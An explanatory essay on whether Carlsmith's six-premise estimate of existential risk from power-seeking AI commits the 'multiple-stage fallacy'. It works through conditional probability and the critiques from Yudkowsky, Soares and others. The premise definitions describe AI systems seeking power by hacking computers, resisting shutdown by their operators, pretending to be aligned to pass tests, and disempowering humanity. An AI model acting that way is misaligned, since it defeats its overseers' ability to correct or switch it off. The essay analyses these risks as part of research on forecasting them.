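# The Multiple-Stage Fallacy Charge Against Moderate Estimates of AI Risk

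## Carlsmith's six premises and what the charge says

Eliezer Yudkowsky coined the term "multiple-stage fallacy" in 2016 for making an outcome look improbable by listing the stages it must pass through, misjudging the probability of each, and multiplying. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, both of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and others have brought this charge against some estimates of the risk that advanced AI will permanently end human control of the future. The best-known target is Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), written at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith split the path to catastrophe into six premises, gave each a probability, and multiplied the probabilities to estimate a risk of about 5% by 2070. A year later, Carlsmith raised the estimate to above 10%.

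A number reached this way is a stepwise estimate. A direct estimate is a single probability for the whole outcome, with no multiplying. Many of Carlsmith's critics hold direct estimates far above 5%. If their charge is right, the low figure came from how Carlsmith laid out the question and is weak evidence about AI. Judging the charge takes some probability theory and a fairly exact idea of what the six premises claim.

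### The multiplication rule

The conditional probability of a claim is its probability on the assumption that certain other claims are true. P(B given A) equals P(A and B) divided by P(A): of all the cases where A holds, it is the share where B holds as well. Rearranging gives P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A), and doing the same thing again brings in a third event:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

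The rule works for any number of events, in any order, whether or not they are independent.

Suppose a walker wants to cross three mountain passes on a day in April. Each pass is open on half of April days, but the same snowfall closes all three. When the first is open, the second is open 90% of the time, and when both are open, the third is open 95% of the time. The chance that all three are open is therefore 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.95, or about 43%. Multiplying 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 gives 12.5%, which is too low because the second and third factors should be the chances that those passes are open on days when the earlier ones are.

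The walker's crossing is conjunctive, meaning that several things must all happen. A shepherd who can take the flock over any of the three passes has a disjunctive problem, in which only one of them must happen. A shared cause like snow raises the walker's chance of crossing and lowers the shepherd's. If the passes opened and closed independently, the shepherd would find at least one open on 87.5% of days. If they tend to close together as strongly as they open together, that drops to about 57%.

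### Carlsmith's terms

Two pieces of vocabulary carry most of Carlsmith's argument. An APS system is an AI with three properties:

- Advanced capability: it outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring real power in today's world, such as scientific research, hacking, military strategy or persuasion.
- Agentic planning: it makes and carries out plans in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world.
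- Strategic awareness: the model it plans with represents, with reasonable accuracy, what would follow from gaining and keeping power over people and the real world.

AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, counts as a planner on this definition but lacks strategic awareness, because it models only the game. A text generator that writes a good business plan on request isn't a planner unless it does so to promote an objective of its own. Carlsmith's capability threshold is fairly low. An APS system need not match humans at everything, and several smaller systems working together can qualify. The category therefore includes some systems that might not be very threatening, which Carlsmith asks readers to remember when they assign probabilities.

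The other term is practical PS-alignment, where PS stands for power-seeking. Carlsmith calls behaviour misaligned when the designers did not intend it and it comes from a problem with the system's objectives. A trading program that loses money because it misjudged a share price is incompetent rather than misaligned. A program that controls an electrical grid is misaligned if, in certain storms, it supplies only town A when its designers wanted it to supply towns A and B. That program may do a lot of harm, but it doesn't gain power or resist correction. Carlsmith worries about systems that do, for example by hacking into extra computers or working to stop their operators from switching them off. Power is useful for almost any objective, so a strategically aware planner with faulty objectives will usually have an incentive to seek it.

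A system is fully PS-aligned if it would not seek power in misaligned ways on any physically possible input, and practically PS-aligned if it does not do so on any input it will actually receive. Practical PS-alignment is much easier to achieve. For example, a system that would seize power if it gained unsupervised control of a weapons factory could still be practically PS-aligned because nobody ever gives it that control. Operators can therefore achieve practical PS-alignment partly by limiting a system's capabilities and the situations it encounters, even if they haven't fixed its objectives.

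### The premises and their product

Carlsmith's argument is listed below with its 2021 probabilities. Each premise after the first is explicitly marked as conditional on the ones before it. Thorstad drops those marks when restating the argument in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, and notes the change. The change matters a good deal when the premises' probabilities are multiplied.

| Premise (by 2070) | Probability given the earlier premises | Running product |
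|---|---|---|
| 1. Timelines: it becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. Incentives: there are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Alignment difficulty: practically PS-aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. High-impact failures: some deployed systems seek power in misaligned ways and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
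| 5. Disempowerment: this power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. Catastrophe: that disempowerment is an existential catastrophe, a drastic and lasting loss of what the human future could have been worth | 95% | 5.1% |

The exact product is 5.14%. Each probability in the middle column assumes that the earlier premises hold. The 40% beside premise 5 is therefore Carlsmith's probability that AI will disempower humanity if people have built APS systems under strong incentives, alignment has proved hard, and misaligned systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage. Carlsmith's overall probability of reaching disempowerment along this path is the 5.4% in the last column.

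Carlsmith gives reasons for each number. The 65% on timelines is based on forecasts by colleagues at Open Philanthropy and surveys of experts, and Carlsmith thought anything under 10% would be "weirdly confident". In the second premise, Carlsmith uses "incentives" broadly. If people want tables and the cheapest tables are flammable, then in this sense there are incentives to make flammable tables, whether or not anyone wants them to be flammable. Similarly, developers might end up with strategically aware planners because those were the easiest systems to train. The 20% chance Carlsmith gives to this premise being false mostly reflects the possibility that collections of specialised systems, which do not add up to an APS system, will do the work instead.

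Carlsmith found the third premise the hardest to assess. Carlsmith expected full PS-alignment to be very difficult but was much less sure about practical PS-alignment. Training that selects strongly against visible power-seeking might help a lot, and ordinary testing should expose many problems before deployment. A system could pass the tests by pretending to be aligned, but Carlsmith regarded this as a fairly specific behaviour that requires particular incentives and must escape detection. However, a company might deploy a dubious system because it is enormously profitable, or because a less careful competitor is about to deploy one.

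If the earlier premises hold, Carlsmith put the chance of a trillion-dollar failure at 65%. Carlsmith left a 35% chance against it because smaller accidents might prompt a response in time, the misaligned systems might be limited in what they could do, and everyone has strong incentives to avoid mistakes of that size. A trillion dollars is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, and Carlsmith stresses that this is far short of disempowering the whole species, which is why premise 5 gets 40%. Carlsmith had not thought much about the last premise, which some people would dispute on the grounds that the AI systems left in charge might create something valuable.

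The two premises at 40% lower the estimate more than the other four combined. The product of those two is 16%, while the product of the other four is 32%.

Carlsmith wrote that the numbers "should be held very lightly", partly because the premises are too vague to settle a bet. When Carlsmith put low-end and high-end figures into all six, the result ranged from about 0.1% to about 40%. Multiplying six premises can produce a range that wide, since six at 32% each give 0.1% and six at 86% each give 40%. The central estimate varied between 1% and 10% with Carlsmith's mood and whichever considerations were salient that day. The whole story also seemed to Carlsmith "a very specific way things could go", and detailed visions of the future usually turn out wrong. Most of the people Carlsmith discussed it with were colleagues and friends already worried about AI, which might have pushed the numbers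 up or made high ones feel normal. Carlsmith published figures anyway, because a phrase like "significant risk" leaves other people little to disagree with.

### Yudkowsky's charge

The charge is older than Carlsmith's report. In a Facebook post of March 2016, Yudkowsky defined the multiple-stage fallacy as listing several stages needed for an outcome, assigning a probability to each, and multiplying them to get a small number. Yudkowsky had earlier called it the "Conjunction Fallacy Fallacy", a clumsier name that makes the target clearer. The conjunction fallacy is the mistake of judging a detailed story more probable than one of its own parts, and the usual remedy is to remember that every added detail lowers the story's probability. Yudkowsky thought people were misusing this remedy. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, an undated encyclopedia article, says that one can make almost any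 proposition seem improbable this way "by staring at it hard enough", including propositions that turn out true.

Yudkowsky's main example was a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015 Silver named six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination, from an opening "Free-for-all" to a convention "Endgame", and put his chance of winning it at 2%. Silver got this figure by assuming a 50% chance at each stage, as he explained in a passage reprinted in Hot Air's *Donald Trump's six stages of doom* (2015). By late March 2016 Trump had passed four of the six. Silver's logic gave him a 25% chance of passing the last two (0.5 × 0.5), while prediction markets, according to Arbital, stood at 75%. Yudkowsky accepted that a low initial probability might have been reasonable, since Trump surprised a lot of people, but objected to still giving him even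 odds at each remaining stage after he had won four, when the market price implied something like 90% and 80%. In May 2016 Silver published a long post-mortem, which Morris (2016) reported in Fortune. In an extract quoted in *We didn't just get unlucky* (2016), a MetaFilter post, Silver says that 2% was too low and that 10% or 15% would have been "entirely appropriate". Raising the chance at each stage to 70% would have been enough, since that gives 12% overall. One surprising nomination can't show that 2% was wrong, or that forecasting by stages usually fails. The 25% is better evidence of a mistake, because it is what Silver's numbers implied after Trump had already passed four stages.

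Yudkowsky's post runs several errors together under one name. They are worth separating, because a forecaster can make one and avoid the others.

The error Yudkowsky puts first is multiplying unconditional probabilities, which produced the 12.5% for the mountain passes. This makes the answer too low only when success at one stage makes success at the next more likely. If a trillion dollars of damage instead frightened governments into shutting down dangerous systems, failures on that scale would make disempowerment less likely, and multiplying unconditional probabilities would make the answer too high.

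A forecaster can know to condition each stage on the earlier ones and still update too little. Yudkowsky suggests that people revise their beliefs less when they imagine a surprising event than when they watch it happen. An exchange about his post shows how this might work. Yudkowsky had called "absolutely ridiculous and egregious" a stepwise estimate by Jeff Kaufman about cryonics, the freezing of people after death in the hope that later technology can revive them. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), Kaufman replied that every figure in the estimate was conditional on the earlier stages having gone well. For example, he thought simulating a revived mind was unlikely to be too expensive, because a world that had got that far would probably have very cheap computers. This was the right kind of adjustment, but a commenter on Yudkowsky's post pointed out that Kaufman's numbers gave only about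 a 3% chance that the freezing and storage would go well. If they did go well, there would probably be a reason, perhaps that cryonics had become big and successful, and nearly all the later obstacles would then look smaller too. Kaufman agreed that it is "really hard" to reason as though one had seen the earlier stages happen, and that this is a reason to take such predictions less seriously.

This is the hardest part of the charge to test. Anyone can check whether a forecaster wrote "given the earlier premises" beside a number, but it is much harder to tell whether the forecaster updated their beliefs enough when choosing that number.

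The next error has nothing to do with conditioning. Multiplying premises gives the probability that all of them are true, and the outcome might also come about while one of them is false. In full:

P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe and all the premises true) + P(catastrophe and at least one premise false)

A stepwise estimate covers the first term. The second term covers outside routes, and a forecaster who forgets them in effect sets it to zero. How much that matters depends on the case. Kaufman deliberately left other routes out of the cryonics estimate after considering the main candidate, physical revival of the frozen body, and putting its probability below 0.1%.

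Last, people tend to give middling probabilities to whatever someone puts in front of them, so adding stages drives the product down. Suppose a forecaster gives a step 70%, and someone then splits it into two equally likely parts. Each part should get about 84%, so that the product is still 70%. A forecaster who is comfortable with 70% and gives it to each part lowers the product to 49% without learning anything. Something similar happened to Kaufman, whose first model had so many categories of "other" that the chance of failure for unlisted reasons reached 75%. Kaufman cut them back in a later version. Yudkowsky thought the danger was greatest for people who have read about overconfidence and so hesitate to say 90% about anything. Yudkowsky added that a motivated sceptic will be tempted to list more stages. Kaufman, who had hoped cryonics would work, resented the insinuation.

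These errors are all in the numbers people choose or the premises they list, not in the multiplication rule, which is a theorem. If each factor is the correct conditional probability and the outcome can't happen by another route, the product is correct, however many stages there are and however small it is.

Yudkowsky's advice nonetheless goes further than the list of errors supports. The post ends with a recommendation that nobody reason in this style at all, and Arbital quotes Yudkowsky calling it "a doomed methodology". One commenter asked whether the fallacy is breaking an event into stages or making these particular mistakes while doing so. Kaufman defended the practice with an example from business, where people routinely estimate what share of visitors will become customers by estimating each step in between. Kaufman thought this worked much better than guessing the overall rate. Another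 commenter, who had taken part in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, remembered its best forecasters using stages all the time. These are anecdotes, but Yudkowsky's case against the method also rested on very few examples, and Kaufman asked for more before anyone called it a fallacy.

Carlsmith cited both Yudkowsky and Kaufman on this dispute. He accepted that a many-step argument can bias an estimate, but added that reducing the argument to one or two premises, or forecasting the conclusion directly, can hide how many things have to happen. So a critic who thinks 5% is too low has to find either a conditional probability that should be higher or a route to catastrophe that the premises miss. The same six steps can also produce a much higher estimate. Someone who gave 80% to premises 3 and 5 and kept Carlsmith's other four numbers would get 21%.

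## The argument that six uncertain steps force a low number

Carlsmith faced the charge publicly in the spring of 2021, when he posted *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* on the Effective Altruism Forum. Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky and Soares, and Ben Pace, who helps run the forum LessWrong, objected to the method in the comments. Soares later stated the objection as a calculation, which makes it easier to test.

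### The first objections

Bensinger started from the report's conclusion and worked back to its method. A 5% risk by 2070 means 95% confidence that no such catastrophe will happen, which struck him as "an awful lot of confidence". He thought the world looked like one where AI ends in catastrophe unless something surprising prevents it. He argued that a long, careful study of a true claim shouldn't end up about 94% sure that the claim is false, and that a miss that large suggests a mistake in methodology. He allowed for exceptions, such as an urn with balls of seventeen colours, where people should be confident that the next ball won't be magenta. His "initial guess" at the methodological crux was the multiple-stage fallacy. He also worried that it was rude to call a careful report's conclusion wrong without going through its premises.

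Carlsmith replied with a case where this reasoning fails. If Bob has got 99 of his last 100 predictions wrong, a sensible person should bet against his next one even if it happens to be right, because the world today would look the same either way. So a good method can leave someone confident of a falsehood. Bensinger's argument is strongest for people who already hold a high direct estimate, as he did. He put the chance of an AI catastrophe above 95% if the first AIs to match top human thinkers in two unrelated hard sciences were as opaque as GPT-3, a language model from 2020, and nothing had yet upended the world order. Carlsmith was open to 5% being too low, though at times it seemed too high to him.

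Bensinger also had a complaint that he called more basic. He thought writers in the effective altruism movement kept publishing estimates of AI risk that were too low, perhaps because "25%" or "70%" makes the writer sound like a crackpot. He didn't claim to know that Carlsmith had done this. It would be a different error from the multiple-stage fallacy, since someone can just as easily lower a direct estimate to sound respectable.

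Bensinger's discussion of the fallacy drew on Yudkowsky's *Hero Licensing* (2017), an imaginary dialogue set in 2010. In it, Yudkowsky's younger self gives his Harry Potter fan fiction a 10% chance of being a huge success, which includes becoming the most-reviewed such story on its site. A sceptic named Pat Modesto asks which factors matter most and assigns a probability to each: 80% for keeping up enthusiasm, 50% for writing fast enough, 25% for getting the story in his head onto the page, and 50% for learning quickly enough from mistakes. The product is 5%, before Pat has considered how readers will react.

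The younger Yudkowsky repeats the Facebook post's objections that the factors depend on one another and that the story could succeed with one of them missing. When Pat offers to ask for conditional probabilities instead, Yudkowsky replies that Pat would have come up with the same numbers, because people pick "something low that sounds reasonable" however the question is worded. He calls the procedure a rhetorical trick, and another character adds that it works even when the victims choose the factors themselves.

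Yudkowsky supports this with a psychological finding called the unpacking effect. When experienced car mechanics separately estimate the probabilities of dead batteries, alternator problems and faulty spark plugs, the total is higher than their estimate for "electrical system failures" as a single category. A list of premises can have a similar effect. With Carlsmith's six premises, a reader sees six points at which the path to catastrophe might end, and may feel that each deserves a decent share of the probability. This is a reason to expect a bias towards low estimates, but it doesn't show how large the bias is in Carlsmith's case. The fan fiction is much weaker evidence, because Yudkowsky wrote most of the dialogue in 2014, when he already knew that the story had succeeded, and anyone can find a success to which a sceptic would have given 5%.

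Pace was also suspicious of the method, but for a different reason. He couldn't think of a great insight that anyone had reached by assigning probabilities to six premises. He preferred the approach of the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who, as Pace described it, examines one simple argument until he finds where it fails. Pace thought a stepwise estimate instead blends pieces of many worldviews into one number without checking whether any of them is coherent. Carlsmith answered that he had the humbler aim of giving best guesses that other people could dispute premise by premise. He added that Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* also makes a many-step argument, but without numbers, which leaves its overall probability of doom unclear. Pace conceded that he had overestimated how firmly Carlsmith held his figures. If Pace's objection is right, the 5% is less trustworthy, but that is no reason to think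 the true figure is higher.

### Soares's arithmetic

In Soares's *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2021), the objection does have a direction. Soares praised the report as well reasoned and agreed that the risk was at least 5%, but thought the true figure was far higher. His argument about the method goes as follows:

1. People who break a claim into steps try to look reasonably uncertain about each step.
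2. Looking reasonably uncertain means giving each step a probability of about one half.
3. Multiplying n halves gives 1 in 2^n, whatever the claim is about.
4. Six steps therefore yield about 1 in 64, or roughly 1.5%, and three steps yield 1 in 8, or 12.5%.

Soares noticed that Carlsmith's 5% is close to the geometric mean of those two figures (the square root of their product), which is about 4.4%. He worried that Carlsmith's probabilities were "mostly an exercise in deploying the multi-stage fallacy".

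The closeness to the geometric mean is a coincidence. If the argument is right, and each step gets a probability of about 50%, a six-step estimate should come out near 1.5% and a three-step estimate near 12.5%. The argument gives no reason for either estimate to land halfway between those figures. Carlsmith's six steps gave 5.1%, more than three times the expected six-step figure.

Carlsmith's six probabilities range from 40% to 95%, and four of them are 65% or higher. Assigning about 61% to every step would give the same product. So the argument's second premise, that people assign about one half to each step, is false of him if taken literally.

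A milder version of the argument survives, in which the forecaster shades each number slightly towards the middle. Small changes compound over six steps. If Carlsmith had raised the probability of each of his first five premises by ten percentage points and left the last at 95%, his estimate would have been 12% instead of 5%. Nobody can tell from the numbers alone whether he shaded them. His 40% for alignment difficulty could be an honest reading of thin evidence, or he could have been reluctant to sound sure. To decide, one has to assess his reasons for the figure, and those concern AI rather than the number of steps.

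Another possibility is that some of the six premises are padding, steps that do little except lower the product. Many worried readers would readily grant the incentives premise and the final premise, that disempowerment would be a catastrophe, but setting both to 100% raises the estimate only to 6.8%. The split between premises 4 and 5 is a better candidate. AI systems that permanently disempowered humanity would almost certainly do a trillion dollars of damage along the way, so Carlsmith could have skipped premise 4 and asked about disempowerment directly. His figures for the two premises, 65% and 40%, imply a 26% chance of disempowerment if the first three premises hold. A forecaster who kept his other figures but answered 40% to the single question would reach 7.9% overall. That difference is noticeable but leaves most of the gap between Carlsmith and Soares unexplained.

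### Three premises instead of six

Carlsmith had anticipated some of this and added an appendix that makes the same argument in three premises. (The appendix also has versions phrased in terms of survival, which he included mainly to deal with framing effects.) The three premises line up with the original six like this:

| Three-premise version | Probability | Original premises covered | Product of the original figures |
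|---|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 1 | 65% |
| Practically PS-aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that look attractive to deploy | 35% | 2 and 3 | 32% |
| Misaligned systems disempower humans on a scale that is an existential catastrophe | 20% | 4, 5 and 6 | 25% |
| All of them | 4.6% | 1 to 6 | 5.1% |

Carlsmith's estimate hardly changes between the six-premise and three-premise versions of the argument, and he rounds both results to 5%. If people gave each step a probability of one half, going from six premises to three would have multiplied the estimate by eight.

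In the middle row, Carlsmith lowers his probability for alignment difficulty from 40% to 35%. The six-premise version let him assume strong incentives to build APS systems. The three-premise version does not, and without those incentives a dubious system is less likely to look attractive to deploy. He gave strong incentives 80%, so the two figures imply that alignment difficulty has about a 15% chance in worlds without them (0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 15% = 35%). A careful forecaster should make this kind of adjustment. The three-premise total in the last row should be at least as high as the six-premise total, because it also counts catastrophes that happen without strong incentives. It is half a point lower, which matters little for numbers this rough.

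Critics can reply that Carlsmith fitted the two versions to each other. He acknowledges that he tried to keep his probabilities consistent throughout, that he had grown used to thinking in terms of the six premises, and that he doubted the appendix did "all that much" to ward off bias. If the six-step product was too low, making the versions agree would carry the error into the shorter one. If he had started with three premises and never seen the other three, he might have written 65%, 50% and 50% and arrived at 16%.

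I think the rejoinder is correct, and it removes most of the appendix's value as a defence. The appendix still shows that Carlsmith noticed the two versions ought to match and made them match, which a forecaster who mechanically said "about a half" to everything would not have done. A proper test would give some people only the three-premise version and others only the six-premise version, then compare their answers. Soares came closest to this when he tried both versions himself. His off-the-cuff estimates came to 77% with three premises and about 69% with six, a drop in the direction he expected but much smaller than eightfold.

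### How many steps the argument really has

Soares gave the appendix a little credit, since a format that drives every answer to 12.5% is better than one that drives it to 1.5%. Carlsmith replied that this assumes the author can freely choose the number of steps. He thinks an argument has a "true conjunctiveness", and a good formulation shows neither more nor less of it than there is. His example is the prediction that next New Year's Day a shark will eat you while lightning strikes you, shortly after you win the lottery. This requires three unlikely and nearly unrelated events, so it is correct to estimate them one at a time and multiply, even though the result is tiny.

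Other arguments look like a long chain, but one cause affects every step. Carlsmith argued, using Silver's forecast about Trump's nomination, that if what mattered at every stage was whether Trump was a very effective campaigner, the forecaster should make that a premise, estimate how likely it is, and then allow for the chance that he wins without it. A commenter in the *Draft report* thread made much the same point about AI. The commenter called the case for catastrophe "brittle and conjunctive" as it stands, because people must be able to build the AI system, decide to build it, and end up disempowered by it despite having every reason to prevent that. The commenter thought it would be more productive to argue directly about any single fact that would explain why several of those things happen together.

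Carlsmith thought three premises were close to the minimum for an argument for AI risk: advanced AI arrives by 2070, alignment is a real problem, and people fail to solve it and lose control as a result. Someone can be sure of one of these and doubtful about another. Carlsmith didn't see how anyone could say that such a short list artificially extended the argument.

This seems to answer the complaint about padding, since it's hard to state the case for AI catastrophe in fewer than two or three separate claims. But it doesn't answer the complaint about shading. Three well-chosen steps at 50% each still give 12.5%, while the same three at 90% give 73%. Soares agreed that some arguments are conjunctive and others disjunctive, but he still objected that a forecaster using this format needs considerable skill at giving extreme conditional probabilities when the evidence calls for them, and he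 saw no sign of that skill in the report.

### Whether splitting a question improves forecasts

Soares and Yudkowsky both assume that people who aren't asked to break a question into stages would give higher and better answers. A forecaster in the 2021 thread suggested that, at least in geopolitics, such answers are too high, because people tend to overestimate the chance of dramatic events and raise their estimates too far when they see a suggestive first step, such as a border clash that might lead to war. Asking how likely each further step is, given the one before, usually brings the estimate down to a more sensible level. The longest chain the forecaster remembered using had four steps. Listing several routes to an outcome, each of them not too improbable, can instead lead people to think the outcome is very likely.

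This is compatible with Yudkowsky's claim that people update too little when they imagine earlier stages succeeding, because the commenter was describing how people react to a first step they have actually seen. Both biases could be real, and a stepwise estimate of AI risk could suffer from one while correcting the other. Geopolitical forecasters also learn fairly soon whether they were right and can adjust, but nobody has had that kind of practice forecasting the end of human control.

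There is little direct evidence on whether multiplying conditional probabilities improves forecasts. niplav (2024), a pseudonymous writer, looked for experiments on the technique and found mostly studies of something else. In a 2006 review, Lawrence and colleagues reported that few researchers had compared split-up forecasts with a control group. In two of the studies that did, people predicted a series of figures over time more accurately when they separately estimated components such as its trend and seasonal swings. Lawrence and colleagues also warned that splitting can make forecasts worse if the parts are less familiar than the whole or the extra judgements tire people out. niplav posted these findings as *The Evidence for Question Decomposition is Weak*, and retitled another version *There is Little Evidence on Question Decomposition* after a reader pointed out that the evidence against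 the technique was equally weak. niplav then had a 2023 version of GPT-4 forecast 100 questions that had resolved after the end of its training data, both directly and by multiplying conditional probabilities. niplav had put 75% on the direct forecasts doing better, but the multiplied forecasts did, with a logarithmic score of −0.206 against −0.439, where closer to zero is better.

The result counts slightly against Yudkowsky's advice never to reason this way. The direct prompt told the model to give only a number, while the other prompt had it list factors and work through them, so the gain may have come from the extra reasoning. A reader of niplav's earlier post had already raised the same problem for human studies, since people who split up a question probably think about it for longer. And if most of the 100 questions resolved "no", a method that pushes every probability towards zero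 would have scored well for that reason alone. niplav still suspected that multiplying pushes estimates too low, but guessed that the benefit of thinking more clearly outweighs this bias.

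## Whether each premise was conditioned on the earlier ones

The first error on Yudkowsky's list was multiplying unconditional probabilities. Carlsmith avoided the crude form of this error by marking each premise after the first as conditional on the earlier ones. The marks, such as the "| (1)–(4)" at the end of premise 5, appear where he introduces the argument and again beside his probabilities.

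His reasoning also takes the earlier premises into account. He says the probability of premise 4 "goes up a lot" once he assumes premises 2 and 3, because people are then probably building systems that would seek power if deployed and that are still tempting to deploy. On premise 5, he says "things are looking dire" if misaligned systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage.

By Carlsmith's numbers, the unconditional probability of a trillion-dollar failure along his path is 13.5%, and that of disempowerment is 5.4%. If he had multiplied those two figures instead of the conditional 65% and 40%, and kept the other four, his estimate would have been about 0.14% rather than 5%.

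Labeling the premises as conditional doesn't show whether Carlsmith raised the later probabilities far enough. This was the main worry for Soares, who called the steps "allegedly conditional". It was also Yudkowsky's main worry about Silver, since Silver, as Arbital notes, certainly knew about conditional probabilities. Carlsmith himself writes that it may be hard to imagine updating on the earlier premises, so that the later ones "may get treated as less correlated than they are". He thought the three-premise appendix would only "possibly" help.

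### Labels in the cryonics dispute

The same two questions came up in Yudkowsky's dispute with Kaufman, whose cryonics estimate was already labeled as conditional. In a footnote to *Breaking Down Cryonics Probabilities* (2011), Kaufman wrote that each guess assumed that nothing above it on the list had gone wrong. For example, the collapse of society and the bankruptcy of his cryonics company are far from independent, so his figure for bankruptcy was the chance that the company fails given that society survives. In 2016, Kaufman wondered whether Yudkowsky had missed this because it was in a footnote.

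So Yudkowsky was wrong about the label, though he may still have been right about the size of the adjustments. A commenter under the repost of his essay doubted that anyone could properly condition each of about 30 events on all the earlier ones, and pointed out that some later obstacles might even become more likely.

Comparing each conditional probability with the unconditional one makes a forecaster's adjustments easier to inspect. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, a stepwise forecast about human-level AI, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) warn that forecasters can "smuggle in unconditional probabilities" by accident or on purpose. They say that some of their own conditional probabilities are quite different from the unconditional ones. This shows that they did not simply reuse the unconditional probabilities for those steps, but even large adjustments may be too small.

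One LessWrong commenter defended the multiplication rule and said the real errors were treating optional stages as required and conditioning so poorly that the later probabilities were underconfident. The commenter suggested imagining a world where the earlier stages have happened, asking what you would have learned there, and only then judging the next stage.

How the earlier stages happened affects what you would have learned from them. The commenter imagined an AI company that has dealt with three problems. If it noticed each problem only after it appeared, it will probably notice the fourth only after it appears, which is too late if the fourth is fatal. If it saw all three coming, there is more reason for hope. Similarly, Carlsmith's third premise could be true because nobody knows how to give an AI safe objectives, or because careless companies find dubious systems attractive. A frightening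 accident might make companies more careful fairly quickly, but nobody would learn from it how to fix the objectives. A forecaster has to weigh both possibilities before estimating the probability of premise 5.

### A worked example

Suppose an outcome requires four stages, and a forecaster thinks the world is equally likely to be "hard" or "easy". Each stage has a 90% chance of happening in a hard world and a 20% chance in an easy one. Within either world, the stages are independent.

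Taken alone, every stage has a 55% chance, halfway between 90% and 20%. Multiplying 55% by itself four times gives 9%. But the first stage is evidence about which world this is. Out of 100 cases, 50 are hard and 45 of those pass the first stage, while only 10 of the 50 easy cases do. So 45 of the 55 cases that pass are hard, which is 82%. The second stage then has a 77% chance, and the later ones rise further:

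| Stage | Chance that the world is hard, before this stage | Chance of this stage, given the earlier ones | Chance of all stages so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 55% | 55.0% |
| 2 | 82% | 77% | 42.5% |
| 3 | 95% | 87% | 36.9% |
| 4 | 99% | 89% | 32.9% |

The correct answer is 33%, more than three times the naive one. A simpler way to get it is to calculate the probability in each world and average the two. Four stages at 90% each give 66%, four at 20% each give 0.2%, and the average is 33%.

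A forecaster might write "given the earlier stages" beside every number but move only halfway from 55% to the correct figure each time. The numbers would then be 55%, 66%, 71% and 72%, and their product would be 19%, which is far too low even though the rise looks sensible and every label is correct.

Carlsmith's probabilities don't rise steadily like this, but that isn't evidence that he failed to update, because his premises, unlike the four stages, are about very different things. Permanently disempowering humanity is much harder than causing a trillion dollars of damage, so its probability can be lower even after a large upward adjustment.

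### Supposing and learning

Experimental evidence supports Yudkowsky's guess that people adjust less when they imagine an event than when they see it. Zhao, Crupi and colleagues (2012), in *Updating*, asked Princeton undergraduates about the 1992 American presidential election. One group watched the experimenter look up whether Bill Clinton had won or lost a particular swing state, then estimated the chance of the same result in a second state. Another group only supposed the first result before making the same estimate. A control group estimated the second state's result without considering a first state.

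The control group averaged 51%. The students who supposed the first result averaged 53%, statistically indistinguishable from the control group, and those who learned it averaged 64%. In the pairs of states that came up, the two results matched 60% of the time. So the students who learned the first result were about right on average, while those who supposed it hardly used it. Their accuracy was almost exactly what answering 50% every time would have achieved.

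Zhao and colleagues suggest that this may come from a failure of imagination. They ask readers to suppose that lions are roaming the neighbourhood and to say what they would then believe about everything else. Most of Carlsmith's premises are about equally far from everyday experience.

The students had no particular reason to think hard, and Carlsmith spent far longer on his premises, but the same mistake also appears in a much more controlled task. In *Contingent Belief Updating*, Aina, Amelio and Brütt (2023) showed people two bags with known mixtures of blue and orange balls. A computer drew a ball from a randomly chosen bag, and participants estimated how likely it was to have come from each one. Some saw the ball's colour before answering, while others were asked to suppose it was, say, blue. Those who only supposed the colour gave answers more than 50% further from the correct probabilities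 than those who saw it, and they tended to adjust their estimates too little. The effect was larger when the colour was stronger evidence, and it was no smaller among people who did well on a test of reflective thinking.

A third group estimated the answers for both colours on one screen. When the two colours were equally informative, comparing the cases removed the whole disadvantage of supposing; otherwise the disadvantage remained. This suggests that anyone making a stepwise estimate could quickly check it by writing down the probability of each premise if the previous one is true and if it is false, then seeing whether the gap looks plausible. Nobody seems to have tried this on Carlsmith's premises, where the evidence is far less symmetrical than in the bags.

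These experiments make Yudkowsky's psychological claim believable. They don't show whether Carlsmith's estimate is too high or too low, because that depends on whether the earlier premises make the later ones more or less likely.

### Soares's common cause

In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares argues that the later stages in a list should look much more likely once the first ones have happened, because a world "one or two surprises deep" into the list probably contains "some underlying force" that links them all. He adds that the future usually surprises people. If it instead follows the first stages somebody named in advance, that person's reasons for naming them probably had some merit, and the remaining predictions deserve more trust.

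He concludes that later conditional probabilities should become so extreme that adding more stages could not lower the total. This is right if the extra stages merely divide up the same outcome, since the total has to stay the same, but it goes too far if they are new requirements. In the example above, the conditional probabilities level off at 90%, because each stage still has a 10% chance of failing in the hard world. Six more stages of the same kind would cut the total from 33% to 17%. The probabilities approach certainty only if the common cause practically guarantees every stage.

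Carlsmith agreed that success at the early stages should reduce doubt about the later ones. He said a common cause should become a premise in its own right, as he had said about Trump's campaigning. For AI, he suggested a fast take-off (a rapid jump in AI capabilities that leaves one or a few systems far ahead), a civilisation that is generally incompetent at handling danger, and "Eliezer is right about stuff in general".

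Carlsmith thought that how easy alignment is must be "pretty uncorrelated, in a metaphysical sense" with when advanced AI arrives or how well society responds. Alignment doesn't become harder because engineers build APS systems in 2040 instead of 2080, though they may have had less time to work on it. So if learning that one premise is true should change someone's mind about another, that is probably because the first is evidence about whose picture of AI is right.

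One premise can be evidence for another without causing it, and a forecaster's conditional probabilities should include such evidence as well as physical causes. Suppose a traveller has an old guidebook that mentions a well in one village and a bridge in another. The well has no effect on the bridge, but a traveller who finds the well where the book put it should become more confident that the bridge is there too.

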